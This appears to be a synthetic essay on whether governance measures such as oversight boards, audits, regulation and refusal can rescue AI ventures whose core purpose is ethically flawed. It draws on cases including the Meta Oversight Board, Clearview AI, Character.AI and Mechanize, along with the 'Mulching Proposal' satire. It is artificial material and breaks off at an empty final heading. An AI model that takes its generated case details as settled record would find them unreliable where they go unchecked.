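# Can governance rescue an AI venture whose core premise is ethically flawed?

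## What is being asked, and what counts as governance?

Some people object to how a venture in artificial intelligence (AI) works, for example because it handles data carelessly, its software makes too many mistakes, or nobody outside can check it. Others object to what the venture is for. Suppose a company wants to open a betting shop on a quiet street. One neighbour complains about noise late at night, and the company can satisfy her by closing at nine. Another thinks that no business should live off people's gambling losses. Closing at nine would not address his objection, and neither would a residents' committee or published accounts. He may be wrong about gambling, but if he is right, these measures leave the problem in place.

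Many of the usual remedies for a troubled AI venture change how it operates but leave its purpose in place. Companies publish transparency reports and appoint ethics boards, and governments order audits, hold consultations and write regulations. The question is whether any of this can help when the objection is to the purpose itself.

A venture's core premise is its purpose, together with anything it could not give up and remain the same venture. The definition covers more than purpose because a stated purpose often sounds harmless. The betting company may describe its purpose as entertainment, but taking bets is part of its core premise because it could not stop and still be a betting company, whereas it could change its closing time. A process reform changes how a venture operates or makes decisions without changing its purpose. In practice, it can be hard to tell a process reform from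 a change to the core premise. For example, a rule capping every bet at ten pence looks like a process reform, but it would probably put the company out of business.

Governance means the rules and bodies that decide, check or limit what an organisation does. Internal governance covers the checks an organisation sets up for itself, such as boards, trusts, ethics panels and safety policies. External governance covers checks by others, such as legislatures, regulators, courts, auditors and citizen panels. Whether a check is internal or external depends more on who created it and who can end it than on who sits on it. A panel of eminent outsiders is still internal governance if the company set it up, pays for it and can let it lapse.

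### Three questions about power

The political philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to separate these complaints in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He starts from power, which he takes to be roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Companies that run search engines, social networks or chatbots have a good deal of it. Lazar asks three questions of anyone who holds power: what do they use it for, how do they use it, and what gives them the right to hold it?

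Each question has its own standard. Substantive justification concerns the "what", and requires that power serve ends that are right. Procedural legitimacy concerns the "how": those in power must act under rules that constrain them and let the people affected hold them to account. Lazar spells this out as a set of constraints. People should know the rules in advance and have some chance to influence them, they should be able to see how officials apply them, like cases should get like treatment, and those in charge should answer for misconduct. He adds that people need a reasonable chance to resist when the other safeguards fail. Proper authority concerns the "who", and requires that those who hold power have the right to hold it. Lazar thinks this right must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. (Many philosophers use the word "legitimacy" for the right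 to hold power. Here that right is always "authority".)

A good answer to one question does not supply the others. Lazar illustrates this with a ruler, A, who governs B, C and D. If A pursues good ends, B, C and D may suffer no wrong today, but nothing holds A to those ends. They therefore live with a standing risk of wrongful interference, which Lazar counts as a loss of liberty in itself. Strict procedures reduce that risk and give B, C and D some power over A, because they can force A to keep to the rules. But somebody still decided that A should rule and which ends count as good. If A alone decided, the others are not A's equals, and the four are not jointly running the life they share.

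In another essay, *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the point to real companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted smartphone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts. Google and Apple controlled the software the apps needed, and they chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly.

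Good results can sometimes outweigh an objection of this kind. Lazar accepts that in a grave emergency unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something that matters enough. But he distinguishes overriding an objection from resolving it, since an overridden objection still stands. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give a clearer example in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, yet it had an excellent reason to enforce the law against murder. Enforcing that law was permissible, all things considered, but it did not give the government a right to rule.

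Some philosophers don't accept that the "who" question stands alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main rival view, Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. For Raz, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. Performing well then does much to establish a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt, who side with Lazar, reply that being excellent with money gives you no right to run your friend's finances, even if your friend is hopeless with it. A follower of Raz could answer that your friend also has reason to value deciding for themselves, so the case is less decisive than it looks.

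The dispute between Raz and Lazar over whether good ends can confer authority is less relevant to a venture with a bad purpose. Its defender has to show that good procedure and proper authority can make up for bad ends, and neither view supports that. On Raz's view, a body that serves people badly also loses its claim to authority, while Lazar requires all three standards together. John Rawls and Philip Pettit, two other theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both allow that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Lazar concedes at most that people who have authorised their rulers have, to some degree, indemnified them against mistakes made in good faith, which weakens the people's complaint but doesn't make the mistake right.

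### The Oversight Board

Lazar's example of good process without authority is the Facebook Oversight Board, now the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, recounts its origins. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, suggested something "almost like a Supreme Court" in April 2018, a little over a week before he faced hostile questions in Congress. In May 2020 the company named the first members, who included former judges, law professors and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It has paid $280 million into a trust that funds the Board.

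Meta has committed to complying with the Board's rulings on posts. According to Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, it has seven days to comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta only has to respond to those publicly.

Lazar judges the Board favourably on two of his three questions, finding that its decisions often seem justified, or at least reasonable, and that its procedure seems impeccable. But he concludes that it "lacks authority to govern". He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of a community, and the Board's claim to do that for Facebook's users rests on one company's unilateral decision to create it. He has a similar doubt about AI laboratories, which decide largely by themselves what counts as safe behaviour in their models.

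His praise for the procedure is probably too generous. Douek argues that the Board applies human rights law shallowly and has too often avoided a definitive answer in the hardest cases, which were the reason for having a Board. Chu adds that Meta appoints the trustees who choose the members, and that the Board depends on Meta for most of the facts in a case. If they are right, the Board falls short on the "how" question too. Lazar's argument still holds, because it depends only on the claim that even a flawless procedure would not fill the gap in authority. *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (Haggart and Iglesias Keller, 2021) found the same gap in other schemes for governing platforms without the state. The designers of these schemes concentrate on the quality of the process and often neglect the public's say in setting it up.

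Still, the Board has some influence over Meta. Campaigners had asked Meta for years to tell users when it removed their posts at a government's request, and Meta agreed only after the Board recommended it. Counts of the Board's wider influence vary widely. Chu reports that only 75 of 266 recommendations showed any implementation between January 2021 and May 2023, while MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share at about 75% of more than 300 recommendations made from 2020 to 2025. Delays and a looser definition of implementation may each explain some of the difference. Neither figure measures what users gained, which Douek says the Board does not track.

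The Board has also won considerable acceptance. Newspapers report its rulings much as they report a court's, and Israel's Supreme Court has cited it as an example of the due process Meta offers. Stone and Mittelstadt think this acceptance does not amount to authority. They distinguish believing that a body has a right to its power from its actually having that right, and point out that the public also thought well of Enron before the fraud came out.

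The Board is an internal check in the sense that it depends on Meta for money. In 2026, its co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would pay for its work through 2028. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had told members it might stop paying after 2028.

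The European Union has an external counterpart. Under its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, users can take disputes over removed posts to independent bodies. National authorities certify each body for five years and can withdraw the certificate. Chu observes that these bodies have the better claim to authority, since their mandate comes from a law that elected representatives debated and adopted. But they need not publish their decisions, which do not bind the platforms, and they give no advice on general policy. A body can therefore be strong on the "who" and weak on the "how", or the reverse.

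Neither arrangement has authority over the purpose of the business. The Oversight Board's charter gives it "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined by this charter", and its remit excludes advertising, data collection, platform design and recommendation algorithms. The European bodies settle individual disputes. Both can help someone who objects to rude or arbitrary moderation, but even wise rulings do nothing for someone who objects to a business that holds people's attention in order to sell advertising.

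### Four things "rescue" could mean

Whether governance can rescue a venture depends on what would count as a rescue. There are at least four possibilities, and the later sections use these four senses throughout:

- Making the venture permissible: after the change, it is morally acceptable to run it.
- Making it less harmful: the purpose stays as it was, but the venture hurts fewer people, or hurts them less.
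- Changing its purpose: the organisation survives, perhaps with the same staff and technology, and does something else.
- Stopping it: the owners, a regulator, a court or a legislature bring it to an end. Here governance rescues the people whom the venture would have harmed, and the venture itself is lost.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A company sells an app that people secretly install on a partner's phone. An AI model reads the partner's messages and reports any signs of an affair. Secrecy is part of the core premise because customers pay for it. We assume, as most people would, that reading a partner's messages in secret is wrong.

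The company now appoints an ethics board, publishes an independent audit and halves the number of false alarms. The partner still doesn't know that anyone is reading the messages, so governance has not rescued the venture in the first sense. Rescue in the other three senses is still possible. The company could reduce the harm to some partners by encrypting stored messages, deleting them after a week and turning away customers who are under a restraining order. A regulator could require that the phone's owner know about the app and agree to it. Adding a notice and a button may look like a typical process reform, but it would remove the secrecy and turn the app into a message-sharing service for couples who want one, which is a different venture. Or a legislature could ban covert monitoring apps outright. Stone and Mittelstadt insist on keeping this last option open because having a method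 for making a system legitimate does not oblige anyone to use it, and they think abolition is more fitting in many cases.

People arguing about AI governance often confuse these senses. A critic who says that no ethics board could save the app means that no board could make it permissible. A campaigner who lobbies for the one-week deletion rule wants to reduce harm, and can fully agree with the critic. They really disagree only if the deletion rule would make the app look respectable and keep it on sale for longer.

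## What makes the core premise of an AI venture flawed?

People who object to what an AI venture is for may have any of five complaints in mind:

- The end is wrong. Apps that undress people in photographs are an example.
- The end is acceptable, but the business cannot do without wrongful means. Critics say this of Clearview AI and its database of faces.
- The product cannot do what its seller claims, as with software that supposedly reads criminality from a face.
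- The venture imposes a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Critics say this of attempts to build superintelligence.
- Reasonable people disagree about whether the end is good. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, is a case of this.

One way to examine each case is to imagine the venture without the part critics object to and see whether a business remains. If much the same business remains, the flaw lay outside the core premise and process reform may be enough. The test shows how much of the business would have to go if the critics were right, but not whether they are right.

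### Undressing apps and Clearview AI

An undressing app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. DeepNude, one of the first, appeared in 2019 and worked only on pictures of women. Its anonymous creator withdrew it within days of the first press reports, saying people were too likely to misuse it.

Someone might defend such an app as a tool for adults who want to alter pictures of themselves. A developer could build that version by checking that the face in the photograph belongs to the user. This would remove the wrong, but it would probably also drive away most of the customers, because they want pictures of people who would refuse. Several governments have moved to ban these apps outright.

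Clearview AI has a much more respectable purpose. It sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from photographs it copied from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. The company had more than three billion pictures when the *New York Times* described it in January 2020, and it has since advertised tens of billions. Its software turns each face into a string of numbers, called a faceprint. When an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns the photographs with the closest faceprints, along with links to their source pages.

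Clearview argues that it collects only what people have already made public, much as Google does, and that the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution protects its right to do so. It also notes that police have used its service to identify child abusers and their victims, and some of the rioters who entered the US Capitol in January 2021.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued Clearview in 2020, objects to the company's faceprints. A woman who posts a holiday picture lets her friends, and perhaps strangers, look at it, but she has not agreed to let anyone with a photograph of her in the street identify her. She also cannot change her face as she could a password. Canada's privacy commissioner objected in 2021 that Clearview puts millions of people who will never be suspects into a permanent police line-up.

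Clearview settled the American case in 2022 by agreeing not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. That reduced the number of people who can search the database but left the faces in it. Asking for consent would go further, but few of the people police are looking for would sign up. Some companies search only the mugshots and driving licences that governments already hold, but that is a different and more limited product. So if taking people's faceprints without asking is wrong, the wrong is part of Clearview's core premise.

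Whether Clearview's premise is wrong depends mostly on what people permit when they make a picture public. Clearview's successes don't settle this. In Lazar's terms, rescuing a child may override the objection of the people in the database without resolving it.

### Claims that cannot be true

Critics of Clearview assume that it works, and much of their worry depends on its working well. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who debate the ethics of AI too readily assume that it works. Audits of hiring software, for example, mainly check whether each group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the highest group's, a rule of thumb from US employment law. They rarely test whether the software can pick out good employees, so a program that chose applicants at random would tend to pass.

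Raji and her colleagues studied 283 AI failures reported between 2012 and 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups: engineering mistakes, problems that appear after release, misleading claims by sellers, and impossible tasks. Better engineering or honest advertising can deal with many failures in the first three groups. An impossible task is one for which "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work".

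Their leading example is reading criminality from a face. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could do this "with no racial bias". That promise did not address the critics' objection, which was that faces contain no sign of criminality to detect. The data for such a system come from arrests and convictions, which depend on what police and courts do as well as on what people do. What counts as a crime also varies by country, and a face cannot carry information about all of this.

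High test scores do not prove the claim either. In 2016, Shanghai researchers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that their software could tell convicted criminals from other people with nearly 90% accuracy. Critics noticed that in the published examples, the other people seemed to be smiling slightly, while the convicts were not.

Some tasks are impossible only until AI improves. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) borrows the same four groups, but it counts a task as impossible if a general-purpose system cannot do it. Raji and her colleagues called fears of AI escaping human control "extremely premature", but AI has become far more capable since 2022. More capable models would still be unable to detect criminality from faces, because there is no real connection between faces and crime.

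Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls systems said to perform such tasks "Impossible AI." He cites Faception, an Israeli company that claims to tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist. If his critique is right, Faception could not drop this claim and keep its business, because the claim is what it sells.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues make a broader argument about predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and basing decisions about them on those predictions. Courts, for instance, use such tools to decide whom to detain before trial. As Sharma summarises their view, these systems have such deep structural flaws that people should presume them illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

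One flaw is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his hearing. That alone doesn't justify jailing him, since a text message reminder might be enough to get him to court. The developer has the burden of showing that the tool leads to good decisions, but could in principle meet it, so this argument doesn't rule out every such tool. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) suggests raising such doubts early, with questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suit it.

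Sharma admits that it is hard to prove a task impossible. He thinks the science is fairly clear that people do not express emotions in one uniform way, yet many researchers and companies think better software will overcome this. He also warns critics against exaggerating what a product can do. A US senator worried that emotion recognition would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. That worry might lead to a ban at protests, but the ban would not help a job applicant whom the same software rejects, and the worry supports the sellers' claim that their products work.

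### Superintelligence and Mechanize

Companies that hope to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, often describe goals few people would oppose, such as curing diseases. Their critics say the attempt could end in catastrophe for everyone, including billions of people whom nobody has consulted about the risk.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can be acceptable. Drivers do it to pedestrians, but each driver adds only a little risk, and pedestrians benefit from roads and can vote on traffic laws. Critics think superintelligence is far from meeting those conditions. A company could avoid this particular objection by not building superintelligence and selling the models it already has. It might still have a large business, though perhaps not the one its founders wanted to build.

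Mechanize has the less familiar goal of enabling "the full automation of the economy". Three researchers from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, launched it in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise doing people's jobs. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company's website described the potential market as "absurdly large", citing the roughly $60 trillion that workers around the world earn each year.

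The founders expect full automation to produce explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, argued that wages could rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

His point about wages is hard to reconcile with the company's aim, since full automation would leave no such roles. His defence then depends on people having other income, but many own nothing that pays rent or dividends. They would need governments to share out the gains, and Mechanize does not control whether governments do so. Some critics add that people whose labour nobody needs would have little power to demand a share. The founders could reply that rich countries already support many people who don't work, and that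 a far richer economy could afford to be more generous.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor for making the world less safe from powerful AI. Her objection is about risk and would stand even if everyone were delighted to stop working. Other people think that being needed is part of a good life and that no income could replace it. Many workers would disagree because they took their jobs only for the pay. Better economic forecasts would help with the dispute over wages but could not settle whether income can replace being needed.

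Mechanize could stop talking about full automation and keep selling the same simulated workplaces, but this would satisfy few of its critics, because they care about what the trained models will do. It could also try to build tools that only assist workers. But a supplier of training material would struggle to guarantee that, since its customers decide how to use the models they train.

### Character.AI

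Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many based on celebrities or fictional figures. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families then brought claims about self-harm, violence and sexual content. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle five of the cases in 2026.

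In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. Afterwards they could still create content such as videos and stories with the characters. The company also said it would introduce a new age-checking system. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users.

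If the flaw was that children could form attachments to chatbots, Character.AI could remove it by banning minors and keep most of its customers. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. If she is right, the company would have had to change what it offered everyone. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, wanted to concentrate on interactive entertainment, in which users make up stories with AI characters for fun. It is unclear whether that would have been a new purpose or a new description of the old one.

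What happened next does not settle the matter. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In a sworn declaration, its new chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and potential investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

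Character.AI was losing a great deal of money before it banned teenage users, and the evidence doesn't support blaming its failure on the ban or the lawsuits alone. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports from the court filings that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from his article. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The ban may have made things worse, but neither account estimates by how much.

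Character.ai's product may well outlive the company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the results of a court-supervised auction. A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and it intends to keep the service running. Disney would pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the technology. Both deals still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

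The terms of the sale exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Dupré (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block an earlier version of the deal over children's privacy. They counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among 21 million American accounts.

The buyer presumably thinks a business for adults can survive, and demand is growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier. But a profitable service for adults would not answer Jain's objection, since adults can become dependent too.

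### Who decides that a premise is flawed?

A venture's founders are usually the first to judge its premise, because in most countries nobody needs permission to start a software company. They often know the product best, but they also stand to make money from it. Who else should have a say depends on the objection. Scientists are well placed to judge whether a face can reveal criminality, and the people in Clearview's database have a special claim to be heard on consent. It is hard to name an expert on whether a world without work would be good.

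Moral uncertainty is different from moral disagreement. Someone is morally uncertain when she doesn't know which moval view is right. For example, a founder might suspect, without being sure, that selling companionship to lonely people is exploitative. She can read the arguments, talk to users and critics, start with a small trial and avoid irreversible steps. Even if she thinks the product is probably fine, believing there is a one in four chance that it is seriously wrong may be reason enough to drop it.

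Moral disagreement is a conflict between people, and it can exist even when nobody has doubts. Besiroglu may be confident that full automation would be good, and a critic equally confident that it would be terrible. Perhaps each should be less sure on learning that thoughtful people disagree. But if Besiroglu considers the critic's view and goes ahead anyway, he has still decided for both of them, and the critic can fairly ask what gave him the right to do so.

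More careful thought by the founders is therefore a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it is not enough to address disagreement. People who disagree also need a decision procedure that both sides have reason to accept, such as a vote or a court ruling. This could settle whether Mechanize may keep operating, and the losing side would have a reason to comply. But the outcome would not give that side a reason to change its mind about whether automating all work is a good idea.

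## Why do critics say that good process cannot repair a bad purpose?

Some AI ethics researchers complain that their field's standards don't cover what a system is for. They argue that a system can meet every standard and still be something nobody should have built, and one of the clearest versions of this argument is presented as a joke.

### A Mulching Proposal

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses the style of a sober case study to describe a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food.

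The company starts with volunteers, pays their families generously, and sells products such as a banana substitute called Nanas. When it runs short of volunteers, it automates. One algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. Another analyses their photographs to pick out those who seem to be over 60. Drones then find the people who are "both old and unloved" and carry them to a processing centre.

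Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks the three authors to make it more ethical. They apply three standards common in research on AI ethics. A system should be fair, meaning free of biases that lead to discrimination; accountable, meaning answerable to the people subject to it; and transparent about how and why it reaches its decisions.

The fairness audit uses 900 photographs of the company's employees and their relatives, who "consented" through their employment contracts. It divides them into 30 groups by race and gender. The system selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The paper calls this bias against white men unacceptable. The engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, after which the rates range from 41.2% to 56.9%.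 This reduces the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from 64 to about 1.4.

The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, and the rates for the other 29 groups have all gone up, so nobody is safer. If the 30 groups were the same size, the company would have taken 9.0% of people before the audit and 49.6% after it. This can count as progress because the test measures only the differences between groups, not how high the rates are. A company would get a perfect score whether it mulched everybody or nobody.

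For accountability, the drone tells people that it has selected them and gives them ten seconds to say whether they think the choice was correct. Anyone who objects can talk to a customer service operator, or "death doula", who can reverse the decision if, for example, the algorithm got the person's age wrong or overlooked their usefulness to society. After a person is killed, the company sends their friends and family the serial numbers of any food that contains the remains. The friends and family have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company will supply a comparable old person "at discounted cost". The algorithm looks for people with few social ties, so many of the dead presumably have nobody to appeal for them.

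The company's transparency measures help its business. The drone lists the variables behind each decision, such as the person's number of Facebook friends and how many Christmas cards their relatives sent. People who narrowly escape get the same list by post, and executives are delighted to learn that these "not mulched" notices make people more aware of the programme, which amounts to free advertising. The company also puts up signs warning of drones, which it treats as a way of getting consent, and collects more data through a website where people can upload their own photographs to see how they would fare. The company also promises not to sue researchers who audit its software.

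Near its end, "A Mulching Proposal" anticipates the objection that its approach "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". It replies, deadpan, that if the objection were right, it would imply some very negative things about the authors' field.

### The argument without the jokes

The reasoning behind the satire is short:

- Fairness, accountability and transparency are standards for how a system operates.
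- Some things are wrong however people carry them out.
- So a system can meet these standards in full and still be seriously wrong.

Strictly, the argument is missing a step. Everything that is wrong in this way might also break one of the standards, in which case full compliance would rule it out. The satire is meant to supply that step by describing a scheme that is plainly wrong and still passes. One example is enough to show that this can happen. It doesn't show that it happens often, or that audits are useless when a system has a decent purpose.

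The tests in the satire concern only how the system operates. If the audit covered age as well as race and gender, the company would fail for targeting people over 60, but it could then pass by mulching young people too. A richer idea of fairness would condemn the whole scheme, since it is unfair to kill people for being lonely. But that idea includes a judgement about what a company may do to people, which cannot be derived from selection rates.

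Some researchers think their field fails to judge whether a system's purpose is good. Gansky and Mcdonald, in *CounterFAccTual*, argue that research on fairness concentrates on the design stage, and that this keeps the people affected from asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. *AI Mismatches* (2025) similarly argues that fairness researchers assume developers should fix flawed systems and never ask what developers should choose not to build. That "never" is an overstatement, because many scholars have asked this question.

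It is hard to deny that some acts are wrong however people carry them out. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences might allow the killing of a few people to prevent a famine. But the justification would be preventing the famine, and the quality of the company's audits would be irrelevant. Consent is a harder case for the critics, because asking people first looks like a matter of procedure. Logan-Nolan's original scheme used paid volunteers, and some readers may find that version tolerable. But a company that took only volunteers would have to give up the automated scheme, which exists because too few people volunteer. A real right to decline would produce a different venture, as would the consent button on the phone-monitoring app.

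The satire cannot show that any real system is like mulching. Many people defend facial recognition, so a critic has to show that something would still be wrong with the best-run version of it.

### Could anyone have said no?

A defender of good process can make a strong case that Logan-Nolan's accountability in the satire is a sham. The ten-second appeal lets people dispute the data about themselves but not the scheme. An operator can spare one person, but no court, regulator or vote can shut the company down. Lazar's conditions for procedural legitimacy demand more, including some chance to influence the rules beforehand and to resist when other safeguards fail, so the scheme fails on process alone. The satire may therefore refute only a weak kind of accountability, and a stronger kind might have closed the company at the outset.

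Critics can answer that organisations mostly practise the weak kind. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed research on why organisations abandon AI systems and concluded that very few tools for responsible AI present abandonment as an acceptable choice. They also surveyed people who work on AI systems. Of the 28 who gave usable responses, most reported no set procedure for deciding whether to build something. In five cases, respondents thought their organisation should have dropped a system that it went on developing. The sample is small and came through professional networks, so it is weak evidence about organisations in general.

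The same study partly supports defenders of process. In a public database of AI controversies, Chappidi and Singh found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these cases, and pressure from users, campaigners, experts or journalists in about half, so outsiders sometimes help to stop a system. But the database had 2,109 entries, and 85% of the abandoned systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. A database of controversies also overstates the role of ethics. In the survey, people mostly attributed abandonment to technical problems, cost or office politics.

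Critics can also answer that strong accountability would not make mulching right. Suppose that everyone over 60 gets a vote on the scheme. If they vote to close it, they are protected because the scheme has stopped, not because it has become acceptable. If the popular old people outvote the lonely ones, the company has a mandate from voters but is still committing murder. A defender might add a rule that no majority may vote to kill people. That rule would be good, but it is a judgement about ends, which the critics said process alone could not provide.

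The critics have the stronger argument, but it establishes a fairly narrow point. Strong accountability can't settle whether a purpose is right, but it gives people who think the purpose is wrong some way to act on that belief. The victims in the satire had no way to do so. Anyone persuaded by the satire therefore has good reason to care at least about procedures that let people refuse.

### Bias as a diversion

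Julia Powles, a scholar of technology law, made this argument before the satire appeared. In a talk in New York in May 2018, she described work on bias as one of the "seductive diversions" that keep people from discussing the power of large technology companies. A study from MIT had recently found that commercial facial recognition did badly with African American women. The obvious remedy is to make the software better at recognising them, but Powles thought this perverse because it would improve the surveillance of people who already face discrimination. She wanted people to ask first whether a social problem needs a computational solution at all, and whether they can still refuse one.

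Powles also considered procedure a diversion. She had followed 15 years of internet governance, in which companies, governments and campaigners all took part. She complained that everyone in such mixed bodies worries so much about being participatory that "you never do anything substantive".

Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later asked which systems deserve to be built, which problems most need tackling, who is best placed to build the systems and who decides. They still saw a role for process. They called for accountability mechanisms outside the companies and open to the public, and said that people must be able to contest any AI system that becomes part of their lives. These measures are close to the strong accountability that Logan-Nolan lacked.

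Legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes the critics' questions in LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. Researchers in his "first wave" try to improve existing systems. Those in the second ask whether anyone should use the systems at all and, if so, who should govern them. He gives the example of lending apps in Kenya, some of which charge as much as 100% interest a year. One person in Nairobi said that the apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck". A first-wave researcher might check that an app's credit scores treat different groups alike, while a second-wave researcher would ask whether the loans help anyone.

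Fairer scoring would only spread such debts more evenly. Still, lending is not inherently wrong, and a cap on interest might turn the same apps into a useful service. The flaw lies in the core premise only if the lenders could not stay in business under the cap.

Powles and Pasquale differ on whether work on bias gets in the way of questions about purpose. Powles's word "diversion" implies that it does. Pasquale thinks the two waves are largely complementary for now, because first-wave research alerts the public to the limits of AI, while second-wave critics slow its spread and give reformers time to work. But he expects clashes, for instance over whether to add more minority faces to facial recognition databases. In an earlier essay, Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, he suggested that investors' wish to see products spread had already cut some important debates short. For the same reason, it is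 plausible that companies would prefer work on bias, since software that recognises everyone has more buyers. Neither scholar measures whether such work draws attention away from other questions.

### Refusal

Scholars who think people should be able to reject a system outright often write about "refusal". *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) compares refusal with two other, more common responses to governments' use of algorithms.

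Supporters of access want to bring more people into digital services. New York, for example, replaced its payphones with kiosks offering free Wi-Fi, partly to help poorer neighbourhoods. James and colleagues cite a claim that the real goal was to collect data on users and make money from it. They argue that giving residents access to Wi-Fi also gives companies access to residents.

Supporters of transparency want people to be able to see how a system makes decisions about them, but people also need the power to act on what they learn. Sometimes the people being judged are the ones who have to be open. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which turned out to be unlawful, the government used an inaccurate automated method to calculate how much welfare recipients owed. Recipients then had to disclose their own finances to prove that they did not owe the money.

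Critics who advocate refusal first ask whether people want the system at all. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced a plan for a waterfront district in Toronto where devices in public spaces would collect data on things like traffic and air quality. A campaign against it called #BlockSidewalk grew from about 30 people to more than a thousand, and one activist said a central aim was to "put No on the table". Many campaigners worried about privacy, but they also objected to a company having so much control over a city. James and colleagues argue, rightly it seems, that complete transparency would not have answered that objection. They also say that a fully transparent project would still not have produced the city residents wanted, but a thousand campaigners cannot speak for all of Toronto. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020 and blamed business conditions in the pandemic,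 so it is unclear how much the campaign achieved.

Refusing is also much harder for some people than for others. Australians who ignored a Robodebt demand could have the money taken from their income, and the government recovered some debts while people were still appealing. *The Manifest-No*, a declaration by feminist data scholars, calls for "no" to be "a real option" online but admits that not everyone can safely refuse. Zong and Matias point out in *Data Refusal From Below* that discussions of refusal often take the standpoint of designers and policymakers. James and colleagues worry that companies will adopt the language of refusal and tell people who complain that they could always have said no.

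Sometimes a refusal changes a project's purpose. In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) describes a research team she belonged to in 2016. The team wanted to build a tool for finding errors and bias in the software that American courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial. They invited community organisers to help design it. The organisers declined because they thought the main problem was that judges were too quick to jail people. The team dropped its plan and instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully detain someone.

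In this case the purpose changed while the people and skills stayed much the same, which is rescue in the third sense. A consultation brought about the change, but only because the organisers were free to reject the project and the researchers were willing to start again.

### Facial recognition in 2026

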